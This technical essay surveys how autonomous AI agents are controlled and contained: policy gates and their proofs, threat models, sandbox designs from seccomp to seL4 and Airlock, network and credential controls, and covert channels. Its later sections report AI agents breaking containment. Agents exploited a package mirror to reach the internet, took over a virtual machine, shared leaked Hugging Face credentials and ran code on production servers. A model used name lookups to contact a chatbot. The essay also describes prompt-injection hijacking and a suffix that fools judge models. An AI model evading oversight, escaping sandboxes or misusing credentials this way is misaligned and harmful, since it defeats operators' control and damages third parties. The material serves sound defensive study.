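# Verifiable Control, Safe Shutdown and Isolation for Autonomous Software Agents

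## What a guarantee about a software agent says

An autonomous software agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model reads a task and produces either an answer or a *tool call*, which is a request for a program outside the model to do something, such as read a file, run code or send an email. The agent's own program carries out the request, adds the result to the text the model reads, and runs the model again. No person chooses the individual steps. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of the field (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), observes that malicious text that would lead a chatbot to write something misleading can lead an agent to run unauthorised code or leak data.

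Engineers have proposed many ways to bound what an agent does, and most come with a claim that certain things cannot happen. These claims vary a good deal in strength. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, a theoretical study of checks on agents, uses an example that brings out the differences. An assistant handles a user's email and payments under three rules:

1. It sends no personal data to a recipient outside an approved list.
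2. It pays no recipient more than a fixed cap in one day.
3. After the user revokes its access, it sends nothing.

### From prompt to side effect

Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay the month's invoices. The agent's program assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the request and a description of the available tools. The model responds with a call to search the inbox, and the program adds the text of the invoices to the prompt. The model then produces a call to transfer money, with a recipient and an amount. So far the transfer is only text. The program passes it to a payment client, the operating system opens a network connection, and the bank's server moves the money. This is a *side effect*, a change outside the agent that its own program cannot undo.

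A control can sit at any of five places along this path. Its place determines what information it has and what else must work for it to hold.

| Place | Example of a control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Training it to ignore instructions inside emails | Produces a tendency, which other text may overcome |
| The agent's program | Offering only the tools that the task needs | Code that the agent starts elsewhere escapes it |
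| The gate | Refusing a transfer that would exceed the cap | Covers only the actions that reach it |
| The operating system | A sandbox, which limits the files, devices, processes and networks a program can reach | A payment looks like any other network traffic |
| The remote service | A spending limit at the bank | Covers that service alone |

A *gate* is a program that allows, blocks or changes a proposed action before it takes effect. Security researchers call it a reference monitor, and much of the work on agents consists of variations on it.

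### Assumptions, property, threat model

A usable guarantee has the form "under assumptions A, property P holds for every behaviour the threat model allows". The *threat model* specifies what the agent or an attacker can do.

*Kairos* (2026) specifies all the parts of its guarantee. The system encloses the agent, its tools, its memory and any processes it starts in one isolated environment, with a gate at the boundary. The threat model lets the agent attempt any operation on any channel, including misleading the gate about an action's purpose. The assumptions are that the isolation layer, the gate and the host machine work correctly, and that the company serving the model does not collude with the attacker. Under these assumptions, every effect that leaves the environment passes through the gate, no effect becomes irreversible before the gate releases it, and a refused effect never becomes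 visible outside. These properties hold whatever the gate decides, even if it approves every fraudulent transfer.

*Complete mediation* is the condition that every path to a side effect passes through the gate. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design with three adapters that stand between agents and their models, tools and storage, requires this condition but concedes that it is difficult to meet in real installations, because agents may already hold credentials or have direct access to files. If the assistant can read a file containing the user's bank password, it could break rule 2 by moving money through the bank's website, because the gate counts only transfers made through the payment tool.

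The *trusted computing base* is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. *Kairos* repeats the classical demand that this base be tamper-proof and small enough for people to validate. Many agent systems fall short of this. The base of *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime that grants agents specific permissions, includes the Python interpreter, the storage system, the host operating system and the human operator who approves requests. The base of *AgentKernel* includes two language-model classifiers. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) objects to relying on such classifiers because a gate that is right 99% of the time leaves an exploitable 1%. If attempts were independent, an agent with a hundred tries would get past such a gate at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and an attacker who can repeat a successful attempt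 would get through more often.

The property P is usually compliance with a *policy*, a precise rule for which sequences of actions the agent may take. A policy is a *safety property* if every violation occurs at a definite, observable moment. All three of the assistant's rules are safety properties. Rule 2, for example, is violated at the transfer that takes the day's total past the cap. A *liveness property* requires that something eventually happen, so no finite record can prove a violation. Ray's example is the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. A gate cannot enforce this rule, because it cannot retract a payment if no confirmation follows, and refusing the payment may block a run that would have complied. Ray proves more generally that gates acting before irreversible actions can fully enforce only safety properties.

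This also explains the appeal of *fail-closed* design, in which the gate refuses an action whenever the checking mechanism errs or gives no answer. Doing nothing never breaks a safety property, but it can easily break a liveness property. For example, an assistant whose gate has crashed obeys all three rules but cannot pay any bills. Treating a refusal as doing nothing is also a simplification, because Ray's model of a refusal leaves out delays, retries and changes to the agent's memory.

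Even perfect enforcement applies only to the rule as written. The *specification gap* is the difference between what people meant and what the formal rule says. Rule 2 caps payments per recipient, so a fraudster with ten accounts can collect ten times the cap. Rule 1 has a deeper problem because deciding whether a message contains personal data takes judgement, while checking rules 2 and 3 takes only amounts, names, a clock and a record of the revocation. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) proves by induction that its system never enters a forbidden state, but the proof assumes a faithful translation from ordinary language into formal rules, which the paper treats as an open research problem. *AgentKernel* likewise assumes a correct policy and does not address how to write one.

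### Mistaken, hijacked and adversarial agents

A *mistaken* agent tries to do its task but gets something wrong, perhaps by misreading the decimal point in an invoice. Nobody chose the error to evade the controls, so fairly crude checks catch a good share of such errors. Such errors still deserve attention in long tasks, where, as Qi and colleagues note, a small early error can cascade into high-impact actions.

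A *hijacked* agent follows instructions that an attacker has planted in something it reads, an attack usually called prompt injection. In EchoLeak, which Qi and colleagues cite, a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot expose sensitive data without a click from the user. Microsoft has since patched the flaw. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) compares the language-model agent with a reference agent that simply follows the plan. Both have the same gate, memory and trusted inputs, and the attacker chooses the untrusted content. The design is insecure if the gate allows an injected call that the reference agent could not have made.

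Hijacking is hard to spot from the action alone, because the dangerous call and the legitimate one may be identical. Ray tested whether judge models could tell them apart, using 123 pairs of cases in which the action and the instruction matched word for word. The cases in each pair differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool's output. A judge with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) rated the unauthorised case as worse in 96.7% of pairs, counting ties as half. A 3-billion-parameter judge scored 56.1%, and one with half a billion did no better than chance.

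An *adversarial* agent works against its operator. It may split a forbidden action into harmless-looking pieces or wait until the controls are weak. *Kairos* and *PerMIT* (2026), a scheme for protecting an agent's long-term memory, both adopt this threat model. *PerMIT* treats the model as an arbitrary strategy over everything it has observed. A theorem that holds for arbitrary strategies also covers mistaken and hijacked agents.

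A guarantee with a stronger threat model tends to cover a narrower property, though. *PerMIT* excludes timing, termination and compromised parts of the surrounding program. Excluding timing matters because a capable adversary could use the delay between messages as a *covert channel*, a way to pass information through something not meant for communication. *Agent libOS* mediates what passes through its runtime, but does not claim to stop untrusted text from changing the model's plan or a trusted recipient from forwarding what it receives.

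### Proofs, statistical bounds and measured rates

A proof covers every behaviour in its model. Rule 2 has a short proof that doesn't depend on any facts about the language model. For each recipient and day, the gate keeps a total *s*, which starts at zero. It allows a transfer of amount *v* only if *s* + *v* ≤ *c*, where *c* is the cap, and then adds *v* to *s*. The total starts within the cap, an allowed transfer keeps it within the cap, and a refused transfer doesn't change it, so the total never exceeds the cap.

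An agent that adapts cannot defeat this guarantee by choosing cleverer transfers, but it can look for places where the assumptions fail. The proof assumes that amounts are never negative, that the agent cannot set the clock, that each check finishes before the next transfer begins, and that every transfer goes through the check (complete mediation). If the agent finds ways around these assumptions, the theorem remains true but may cover less and less of what the agent does.

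Rule 1 depends on a fallible judge, so the best available claim about it may be a statistical bound that holds for a stated distribution. Ray uses conformal calibration, in which the operator collects known violations, has the judge score them, and sets the blocking threshold so that the chance of missing a violation is at most δ/*H*, where *H* is the number of steps in a task. The expected share of tasks with a violation is then at most δ. This method assumes no particular shape of distribution, but new violations must be *exchangeable* with the collected ones, which roughly means that nobody could tell the two sets apart statistically.

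Meeting the bound can require blocking many legitimate items. Ray tested 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks and injected attacks. At a target of 5%, every judge's threshold blocked everything. At 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations and blocked 78% of the legitimate items.

An adaptive opponent will break exchangeability. If the opponent can raise the miss rate by at most η at each step by editing the text that the judge reads, Ray's bound over *H* steps becomes δ + *H*η. With δ = 0.05, η = 0.02 and twenty steps, the bound rises from 5% to 45%. The real η may be much larger. At a fixed threshold, one 16-token suffix claiming an administrator's approval raised the miss rate of 8 out of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points.

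The weakest and most common claim is a measured failure rate. In Ray's closed-loop test, attacks succeeded in 45 of 949 runs without a gate and in 4 of 949 with one. The gate blocked 78% of calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. The drop in successful attacks holds for this agent and the attacks tested, but it gives no bound on attacks that nobody tried. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) calls it a plain fallacy to infer that a model is robust because a search for attacks failed.

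Measured rates are also hard to interpret because blocking an action changes what the agent does next. Ray reran 389 tasks with and without a gate, and found that 34 attacks succeeded only without it and 5 only with it. For a lighter gate, the figures were 29 and 22, so it enabled nearly as many attacks as it stopped. Ray also constructs two systems that behave identically without a gate and have judges with identical error rates. After a refusal, one stops and the other proposes a new violation. Ungated runs cannot reveal this difference, however many there are, which seems a good reason to distrust any failure rate calculated by replaying old logs.

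An adversarial agent may interfere with the measurement. *BenchShield* (2026), a system for protecting agent benchmarks, therefore treats the agent being tested as an adversary that can edit files, adapt to feedback and exploit mistakes in the test's code.

### Why most proofs leave the model out

It would be more satisfying to prove that the model never proposes a bad transfer. Neural-network verification aims at theorems of this general kind. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) defines the problem as showing, for a given network *f*, set of inputs *X* and property ψ, that ψ(*f*(*x*)) holds for every *x* in *X*. A test checks only one of these inputs. The property researchers study most is local robustness, for example that no small change to the pixels of a given image alters its label.

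For networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, exact verification is NP-complete, and known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. Faster methods compute ranges that certainly contain the true output, but these ranges can be too wide. Suppose a network takes two inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ between −1 and 1, computes *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂, and then adds the results. The output is 2*x*₁, which lies between −2 and 2. A method that tracks each intermediate range separately gets −4 to 4, and the excess width compounds from layer to layer. Better methods track how the intermediate values depend on each other, but they use more memory.

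The field's annual competition gives a fair picture of what verification tools can handle. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the leading tool settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, are harder to verify. The competition's dedicated transformer benchmark uses image classifiers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the benchmark's designers made these classifiers shallow and narrow on purpose. The modest agent in Ray's closed-loop test is some ninety thousand times larger than these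 classifiers.

Results on text are similarly small. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, verify sentiment classifiers of up to six layers against changes to a single word, and describe transformer verification as still "at a very early stage". *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that one earlier method proved intractable at the size of BERT, a language model from 2018. Ladner and colleagues cite a more ambitious proposal from September 2026, ZonoGPT, for verifying large GPT models.

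The variety of possible inputs and the difficulty of stating what to prove may be bigger obstacles than scale. An agent's input is a string of tokens (word fragments) with almost any content, and Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ strings of length ten. A verifier that can only query the model must try them all in the worst case. Agarwal and colleagues see restricting inputs to sets with a compact formal description as a way forward, but emails from strangers do not come from such a set. Unlike robustness to a changed word, a requirement such as "does not pay fraudulent invoices" is also hard to write as a formula over the network's outputs.

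Most designers therefore assume the model might do anything and prove facts about the machinery around it. *Right to History* (2026) proposes a kernel that keeps tamper-evident records of agents' actions. It calls agents "not formally verifiable" and relies on the kernel instead, although the kernel has no machine-checked proof yet either. This approach is attractive because a proof like the one for rule 2 still holds after any change of model. However, that proof does not show whether the assistant paid the right invoices.

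## How sandboxes separate an agent from its host

A sandbox can block ways around the gate, such as the assistant's access to a file containing the user's bank password. Sandboxes differ mainly in which program handles a request to open a file, and so in which program must be free of exploitable bugs.

On an unprotected Linux machine, the agent's code opens a file by making a *system call*, a request to the operating system's kernel, which has full control of the machine. The code puts the number of the call (`openat`) and the memory address of the file's path in processor registers, then executes an instruction that switches the processor to the kernel. The kernel finds the file, checks the user's permissions and returns a *file descriptor*, a number the code uses to read and write the file. The agent runs with the user's permissions, so it can open the password file as well as the invoices.

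### Filters and containers

The Linux feature seccomp attaches a small filter to a process. The kernel runs the filter at the start of every system call, and the filter can allow the call, refuse it or refer it to another process. The filter can read the call's number and the contents of the registers, but not the memory they point to. When a process calls `openat` to open a file, a register holds only the address of the file's path, so the filter can block `openat` entirely but cannot let an agent open invoices while refusing it the password file.

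Landlock, another Linux feature, restricts file access by path. A process gives the kernel a list of directories and the operations it may perform in each, and after that neither the process nor its children can lift the restriction. Files that were already open keep their old rights, so the program that launches the agent must not pass it an open descriptor for the password file.

A container combines several kernel features. Namespaces give the process its own view of files, processes and networks, control groups limit its memory and processor time, and seccomp usually blocks some system calls. Inside the container, the path to the password file leads into the container's own file tree, which has no password file unless someone added one.

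All of this adds little startup time or memory use, because there is no second kernel. But the agent still runs on the host's kernel, and a bug in any part of that kernel the agent can reach may give it control of the whole machine. Restricting which parts it can reach is hard for general-purpose software. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), which describes how Amazon chose an isolation method for its cloud functions, reports that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224. An agent that installs packages and runs whatever tools it finds presumably needs closer to 224.

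### gVisor

gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel between the agent and the host. This kernel, called the Sentry, is an ordinary process written in Go, a memory-safe language. When the agent's code calls `openat`, gVisor diverts the call to the Sentry, which looks up the path in its own tables. For a file on the host, the Sentry asks a helper process called the Gofer, which opens the file and may pass back a descriptor. The Sentry then reads from the descriptor directly.

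The project's documentation says that gVisor never passes system calls directly to the host. To break out, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host's kernel, which share no code. The Gofer is another target. According to gVisor (2019), a compromised Gofer could access files but not the host's network. The same document says that the Sentry cannot open files. gVisor's *Security Model* now makes an exception for directfs mode, so the operator has to know which mode is running.

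A gVisor sandbox has no Linux guest to boot, and it can take and release memory as it runs. However, moving in and out of the sandbox adds relatively high overhead to each system call. Programs also cannot use kernel features that the Sentry lacks. This no longer seems a serious obstacle for agents, since Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, ran three agent programs and a Chrome browser in gVisor. One of the agents, OpenClaw, could not display a screenshot in its own interface, so it uploaded the image to a public hosting service and replied with the link. The sandbox worked as designed, because the agent was allowed to make the connection it used for the upload.

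### MicroVMs

A virtual machine gives the agent its own complete kernel, and the processor separates this guest kernel from the host. Firecracker, which Agache and colleagues built for Amazon, runs stripped-down virtual machines called microVMs. The guest kernel handles `openat` in full, using a file system on a virtual disk. To read data that isn't already in its memory, the guest kernel requests numbered blocks from the virtual disk, and the Firecracker process on the host reads them from a disk image.

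Agache and colleagues chose to expose blocks instead of files for security, because file systems are large and complex, and exposing one would let the guest reach much more of the host's kernel. The host therefore never receives a file name and cannot enforce rules about paths. To keep the guest from reading the password file, the operator has to leave it off the disk image.

An agent that takes over the guest kernel still needs a bug in KVM or Firecracker to reach the host. KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, has about 120,000 lines of code. Firecracker has about 50,000, compared with over 1.4 million in QEMU, the general-purpose alternative. Firecracker also runs in its own sandbox, whose seccomp filter allows only 24 system calls and 30 kinds of device request.

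Firecracker starts application code in under 125 milliseconds and uses about 3 MB of memory per microVM beyond what the guest is given, compared with about 131 MB for QEMU. Amazon's smallest functions have 128 MB each, so QEMU would more than double the memory they take up. Firecracker needs a trimmed guest kernel to start this quickly, because the standard Ubuntu kernel added 900 milliseconds. Disk access was slow in the 2020 version, which managed about 13,000 small reads per second on hardware capable of 340,000.

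In a July 2026 talk reported by The Stack, OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj argued that microVMs are the best choice for agents. He objected that an attacker could compromise gVisor and then attack the host from there. But an attacker would escape Firecracker the same way, and according to the gVisor project, the code that imitates a virtual machine's devices can be more complex than a simple system call. A better argument for Firecracker may be its record of running code from hundreds of thousands of Amazon customers, though presumably few of them were trying to escape. Both projects rely largely on the host's configuration to prevent attacks through shared hardware, such as caches. The choice of isolation made little difference in the Hugging Face attack later that month, because OpenAI's agents escaped through a flaw in a package proxy they had permission to use.

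### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is an instruction format for programs that run inside another program, called the runtime. It has no instruction for making a system call, so the code can only call functions that the runtime supplies. Under WASI, the standard set of such functions, a program opens a file by naming a path relative to a directory for which it already holds a handle. The runtime checks that the path stays inside that directory and makes the system call itself. A program therefore cannot open the password file without a handle for the directory containing it.

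A WebAssembly sandbox doesn't have to boot a kernel, and the program's memory grows in steps of 64 KiB. However, the compiler that turns WebAssembly into machine code has to be trusted, because one missing bounds check could expose the runtime's memory. Ordinary Linux programs also have to be recompiled. Amazon rejected language-level isolation because its customers run arbitrary Linux programs. Most agents do too, so WebAssembly suits single tools better than whole agents.

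| Sandbox | Code that handles `openat` | What an escape to the host requires |
|---|---|---|
| seccomp, Landlock, containers | The host's kernel | A bug in any kernel code still within reach, or a careless configuration |
| gVisor | The Sentry, with the Gofer for host files | A bug in the Sentry and then one in the host's kernel |
| Firecracker | The guest's kernel, with the host supplying disk blocks | A bug in KVM, or one in Firecracker and then one in the host's kernel |
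| WebAssembly | A function in the runtime | A bug in the compiler, the runtime or a supplied function |

### What a verified kernel adds

Every entry in the last column includes a bug in some large program that nobody has proved correct. The seL4 microkernel is the best-known attempt to avoid relying on unproved code. In 2009, researchers at NICTA, an Australian research centre, completed a machine-checked proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C behave only as an abstract specification allows. The proof took about 20 person-years and rules out bugs such as buffer overflows and crashes.

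A kernel this small doesn't contain a file system. To open a file, a program sends a message to a separate file server. The kernel delivers the message only if the program holds a *capability* for that server, an unforgeable token that grants access. Later proofs showed that a correctly configured seL4 system prevents a component from changing or reading data for which it has no capability. These proofs don't cover the file server. A bug in it could return the password file to anyone permitted to contact it, but a component without a capability for the server cannot contact it.

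The proofs apply to particular builds of the kernel. The 32-bit Arm build had the most complete proofs, which extend to the compiled binary, while the 64-bit Intel build had a proof of the C code only. An agent that depends on Linux would need support for virtual machines, which had fewer proofs. The original proof covered a single processor core.

The proof also assumes that the hardware works as its manual describes, the boot code leaves the kernel in a correct initial state, a few hundred lines of assembly are correct, and devices that write directly to memory are trustworthy or confined. The confidentiality theorem does not cover timing, so two components could still communicate through the delays they cause each other. To escape, an adversarial agent would have to exploit one of these gaps or the unverified programs running on top of the kernel.

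### Airlock: a separate machine for the supervisor

Agent systems usually have a *supervisor*, a program that checks the agent's file and network requests and keeps the logs. An agent that takes over the supervisor's machine can change both the rules for those requests and the logs. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) considers this a realistic threat because agents have already escaped from containers and virtual machines through bugs and misconfigurations.

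In OpenShell, Nvidia's runtime for agents, a small process called the broker starts the agent, intercepts its network calls with seccomp and restricts its file paths with Landlock. The supervisor typically runs in a second container on the same host, so one bug in the host's kernel could expose both containers.

Airlock puts the agent and the supervisor in two separate *confidential virtual machines*. The processor and its firmware keep the memory of such a machine secret even from the host's operating system. The prototype uses Arm's version of this technology, the Confidential Compute Architecture. The agent's machine has no usable disk or network card, and its only routes to the outside lead through the supervisor's machine. A request to open a file takes these steps:

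1. The kernel in the agent's machine writes the request into memory that only the two machines share.
2. The firmware notifies the supervisor's machine without involving the host.
3. A program there finds the path inside an exported directory, without following links that lead out of it, and a policy engine allows or refuses the request.
4. If the engine allows it, the program opens the file, returns a handle with fixed rights and queues a record for the log.

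The supervisor handles network connections similarly, opening each permitted one itself. An agent that has taken over its own kernel can fabricate requests, but the supervisor still checks their destinations.

The guarantee for files appears weaker. The user's file policy applies to requests from the agent's user account, and the agent's own kernel reports which account sent each request. A compromised kernel could presumably mislabel a request from the agent as coming from one of the system's own processes. The policy engine would then apply only the rules for those processes, so those system rules need to be as strict as the user wants for the agent.

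#### Attestation and the audit log

*Attestation* lets an outsider check what is running. The firmware computes a hash of each machine's initial state and issues a token containing this hash and a fresh challenge, which prevents reuse of old tokens. In Airlock, the token also shows that the agent's machine shares memory only with the supervisor's. A booking website could use the token to verify that a request came from an agent confined under a known policy. Attestation does not show that the agent is honest or that nobody has compromised the software since it started.

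The log covers file operations and network connections, but not the content of what the agent sends. Each record includes a hash of the previous one, and the supervisor's machine sends the records in batches to Azure Confidential Ledger, an external service that accepts new entries and never changes old ones. A new HTTPS connection waits until the ledger has stored its record, but file accesses, unencrypted web requests and name lookups do not. An attacker who takes over the supervisor's machine can therefore erase the last few seconds of records for those three operations. The attacker cannot alter earlier records without leaving evidence, but nothing logged after the takeover can be trusted.

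#### Measured costs

No commercially available processor had the necessary Arm extensions, so Abdollahi and colleagues measured performance on a development board that emulates them in software. They call the results a best-effort approximation.

| Measurement | Without Airlock | With Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Socket round trip, 64 bytes | 35.3 µs | 30.9 µs |
| Socket round trip, 256 KB | 171.8 µs | 374.5 µs |
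| Socket throughput | Baseline | 51–70% lower |
| Mean time for an agent task | 85.7 s | 91.4 s |
| The same, with the audit log | Not applicable | 95.0 s |

Despite the loss of throughput, tasks took only about 7% longer overall with Airlock, because the agent spent over 70% of its time waiting for the language model. Local work took 33% longer. The 7% figure is rough because it averages six runs of twelve tasks in which the agent took varying numbers of steps. Disk-heavy tasks finished 4% faster with Airlock.

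For most file operations, the overhead was at most 14%. For programs that force every write to disk, as databases often do, throughput fell by 35% and the typical write took 2.5 times as long. The supervisor's machine also used one of the three available processor cores and 1 GB of the 3 GB of memory, far more than Firecracker adds.

#### Assumptions and exclusions

The paper supports its security claims with an analysis of the design, and its experiments test function and speed, not resistance to attack. Airlock removes the host from the trusted computing base, which still contains the processor, the firmware and everything in the supervisor's machine, including a full Linux kernel that nobody has verified. By default, this kernel processes network packets from the agent's machine, so a bug in that code could let a capable agent break into the supervisor's machine.

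Abdollahi and colleagues exclude denial of service, so a malicious host can stop the agent or delay its requests. They also exclude physical attacks and the misuse of permitted services. If the policy allows the agent to reach an email provider, Airlock does not check what the agent sends there. Stored data needs separate protection against someone restoring an old copy of the disk.

Some covert channels also remain. The agent's machine must still contact the host to read certain device settings, and an agent working with a malicious host could encode data in the values or timing of these accesses. It could also send data through contention for shared hardware. On the current generation of Arm interrupt controllers, the host can see that a signal is passing between the two machines.

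### Grading sandboxes

An operator choosing among these designs has little to compare them by. The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a community project from March 2026, proposes a common scale. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion article by the chief executive of the software company Coder, explains how it works. The taxonomy divides a sandbox into seven layers: compute, resource limits, files, network, credentials, actions and logging. Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4:

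- 0: there is no enforcement.
- 1: enforcement is cooperative, so the agent's process can ignore it.
- 2: software enforces the limit, and the process cannot bypass it from inside, but an operator could reconfigure it.
- 3: the kernel enforces the limit irreversibly, as with seccomp and Landlock.
- 4: enforcement is structural, meaning that the protected resource does not exist inside the sandbox.

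The scale exposes weak arrangements well, such as a proxy setting that the agent's code can ignore. It is less informative about sandboxes near the top. A microVM counts as structural whether its monitor has 50,000 lines of code or 1.4 million, and the score leaves out the chance of an exploitable bug in either. The taxonomy treats data theft as addressed if files, network and credentials all score at least 2. The article gives the network boundary in the Hugging Face incident about a 2, a passing score, although agents broke through it. It gives credentials a 0 or 1, so the sandbox would have failed overall. TechRadar also reports that nearly all of the project's 26 product scores come from reading documentation, although the project supplies a probe for testing a real sandbox.

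In *AI Sandboxes*, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) grade the claims people base on a sandbox rather than the sandbox itself. They describe a sandbox as an experiment with eight parts: the system under test, its environment, the boundary, the inputs the experimenter controls, the monitors, the means of intervention, the preserved evidence and the remaining risk. They grade the evidence on fifteen dimensions, and a claim's grade can be no higher than the lowest grade among the dimensions it depends on.

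When products are combined, the community taxonomy takes the highest score at each layer, which is reasonable only if the stronger product covers every route through that layer. Singh and colleagues propose the opposite rule, under which strong evidence in one place cannot make up for a gap elsewhere. For example, Airlock's timings are good evidence about the emulated board, but a claim about its speed on real Arm hardware is only as strong as the evidence that the emulated board behaves like that hardware.

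## Network access, credentials and other paths out of a sandbox

Even a sandbox that no program can break has openings, because an agent with no outside connections could do very little. The invoice assistant must reach a language model, the user's mailbox and the bank. A coding agent also needs to download software packages. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes research sandboxes that gave agents a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install packages, with network limits that varied by workload.

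An operator can draw these openings as a graph, with an arrow from program A to program B whenever A can make B do something. When a company says that an agent has no direct internet access, it means that no arrow leads directly from the agent to the internet. Containment also requires that there be no indirect path, except through programs that reliably pass nothing on.

### The openings and their controls

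Under *deny by default*, a firewall drops all *egress* (traffic leaving the sandbox) unless a rule permits it. Often the only permitted route leads to a proxy, which checks each requested host name against a list of allowed ones. If the connection is encrypted, the proxy normally sees the host name but not the page or the account, unless it decrypts the traffic. An entry for a code-hosting site therefore allows both downloads from the operator's own project and uploads to a stranger's. GitLab (2026) argues that as models get better at finding and combining flaws, each system on such a list extends what agents can affect, so operators should choose entries that keep that reach small.

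Name lookups are an easily overlooked way out of a sandbox. Before a program connects to a host, it asks a resolver for the host's numerical address, and the resolver may forward the query to a server run by the domain's owner. The query can leave the sandbox even if the firewall would block the connection itself. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model used name lookups to send questions to a public chatbot. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), OpenAI then added blocks at two independent layers and restricted lookups to approved domains and record types.

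A package mirror is an internal server that supplies software so that sandboxes don't have to contact public registries. Many mirrors fetch missing packages from the internet on request, so they have internet access that the sandbox lacks. If a flaw lets the agent choose what the mirror fetches, the agent can use the mirror as a proxy with no allowlist of destinations. A safer mirror holds packages that the operator loaded in advance and has no outbound connection while agents run, but someone has to predict which packages the agents will need.

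Two agent runs can communicate through any shared storage that one can write to and the other can read, including a cache or a package server that accepts uploads. Making the service read-only may not be enough, because a cache can still reveal what other runs have requested. The control for this is to give each run its own copy of every service and delete that copy afterwards.

An agent that holds a credential, such as a password or an access token, can disclose it or use it for something other than the task. In *credential brokering*, a proxy outside the sandbox holds the credential and attaches it to approved requests, so the agent never receives it. An attacker who sends the invoice assistant a malicious email then can't trick it into revealing the mailbox password, but could still trick it into misusing the mailbox through the proxy. Short-lived tokens limited to one purpose reduce that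 risk. For example, a token that only allows reading invoices for fifteen minutes can't be used to send mail, and a thief can't use it after it expires. These measures don't protect credentials that other people have left in public places, which an agent can use once it is online.

An agent can also get around a sandbox's limits through other agents. If it has no internet access but can message an agent that does, it can ask that agent for anything on the internet. Operators should therefore treat a group of agents that can communicate freely as having the combined permissions of all its members. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company meant most agents in training and evaluation to work alone, and gave some of them a tool for delegating work to others. Such a tool lets the operator decide which agents may communicate, provided they have no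 other way to do so.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Butler Lampson set out the general problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer wants to run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that it doesn't pass the data to the program's owner. Access controls can stop the program from writing to the owner's files or sending the owner messages. But Lampson pointed out that the program could also hide information in the bill for its services, or signal it by varying how heavily it loads the machine while another program watches. He called the effect on the machine's load a covert channel.

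Lampson's simplest solution was total isolation, in which a confined program calls no other program. Since this rules out most useful work, he also gave a weaker rule, another form of the graph condition, under which a confined program may call only programs that are trusted or themselves confined. A package mirror with internet access is not confined, so a sandbox that uses one is secure under this rule only if the mirror deserves trust.

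To control covert channels, Lampson proposed that the customer specify the program's effect on each channel in advance and that the system enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating pointless disk accesses. He recognised that enforcement could add a lot of overhead, and suggested that a customer who could tolerate some leakage might limit its rate instead. Such a limit protects large secrets better than small ones. At one bit per second, a 256-bit cryptographic key leaks in just over four minutes, while a 10-gigabyte file takes about 2,500 years.

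Proofs of isolation usually leave out these channels. The confidentiality theorem for seL4 excludes timing, as does *PerMIT*, and Airlock doesn't cover some contention for shared hardware. Such a proof typically describes the machine as a set of memory locations and registers that change step by step, then shows that changing one program's secrets never changes what another program can read. The description omits how long each step takes. Including that would require an exact account of caches and other internal parts of the processor, which manufacturers' manuals generally don't provide.

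More basically, the stronger theorem would be false on most ordinary machines, because two programs that share a cache affect each other's speed. To make the theorem true, the operator would have to divide the cache between programs, clear it whenever the processor switches between them, or run them on separate machines. These options all waste some hardware capacity, so cloud providers and AI companies are reluctant to use them everywhere.

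### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where companies and researchers publish AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to see the models' full ability, so it relied heavily on isolation.

OpenAI assumed a boundary in which each run had its own container and separate network controls kept the containers off the internet. The containers got packages from an internal installation of Artifactory, JFrog's package server. Artifactory had internet access, and many workloads used the same credential for it. In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) stressed that the evaluation did not give the models direct internet access.

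Agents had been misusing the service for some time. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw the messages and some of the forbidden access. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but said there was no need to stop it.

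Heavy use by the agents then brought Artifactory down on 4 July. OpenAI found signs that someone had gained administrator access, so it rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the flaw it knew about. The rebuilt service came online early on 6 July, and agents reached the internet through it less than two days later.

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
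| 8 | Agents reach the public internet through the rebuilt package service |
| 9 | An agent takes over the virtual machine around its sandbox. The network controls refuse it a direct connection, and it gets out through the package service |
| 10 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shares them with other agents |
| 11–13 | Agents run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and download four private code repositories |
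| 16 | Hugging Face discloses that it has had a security incident |
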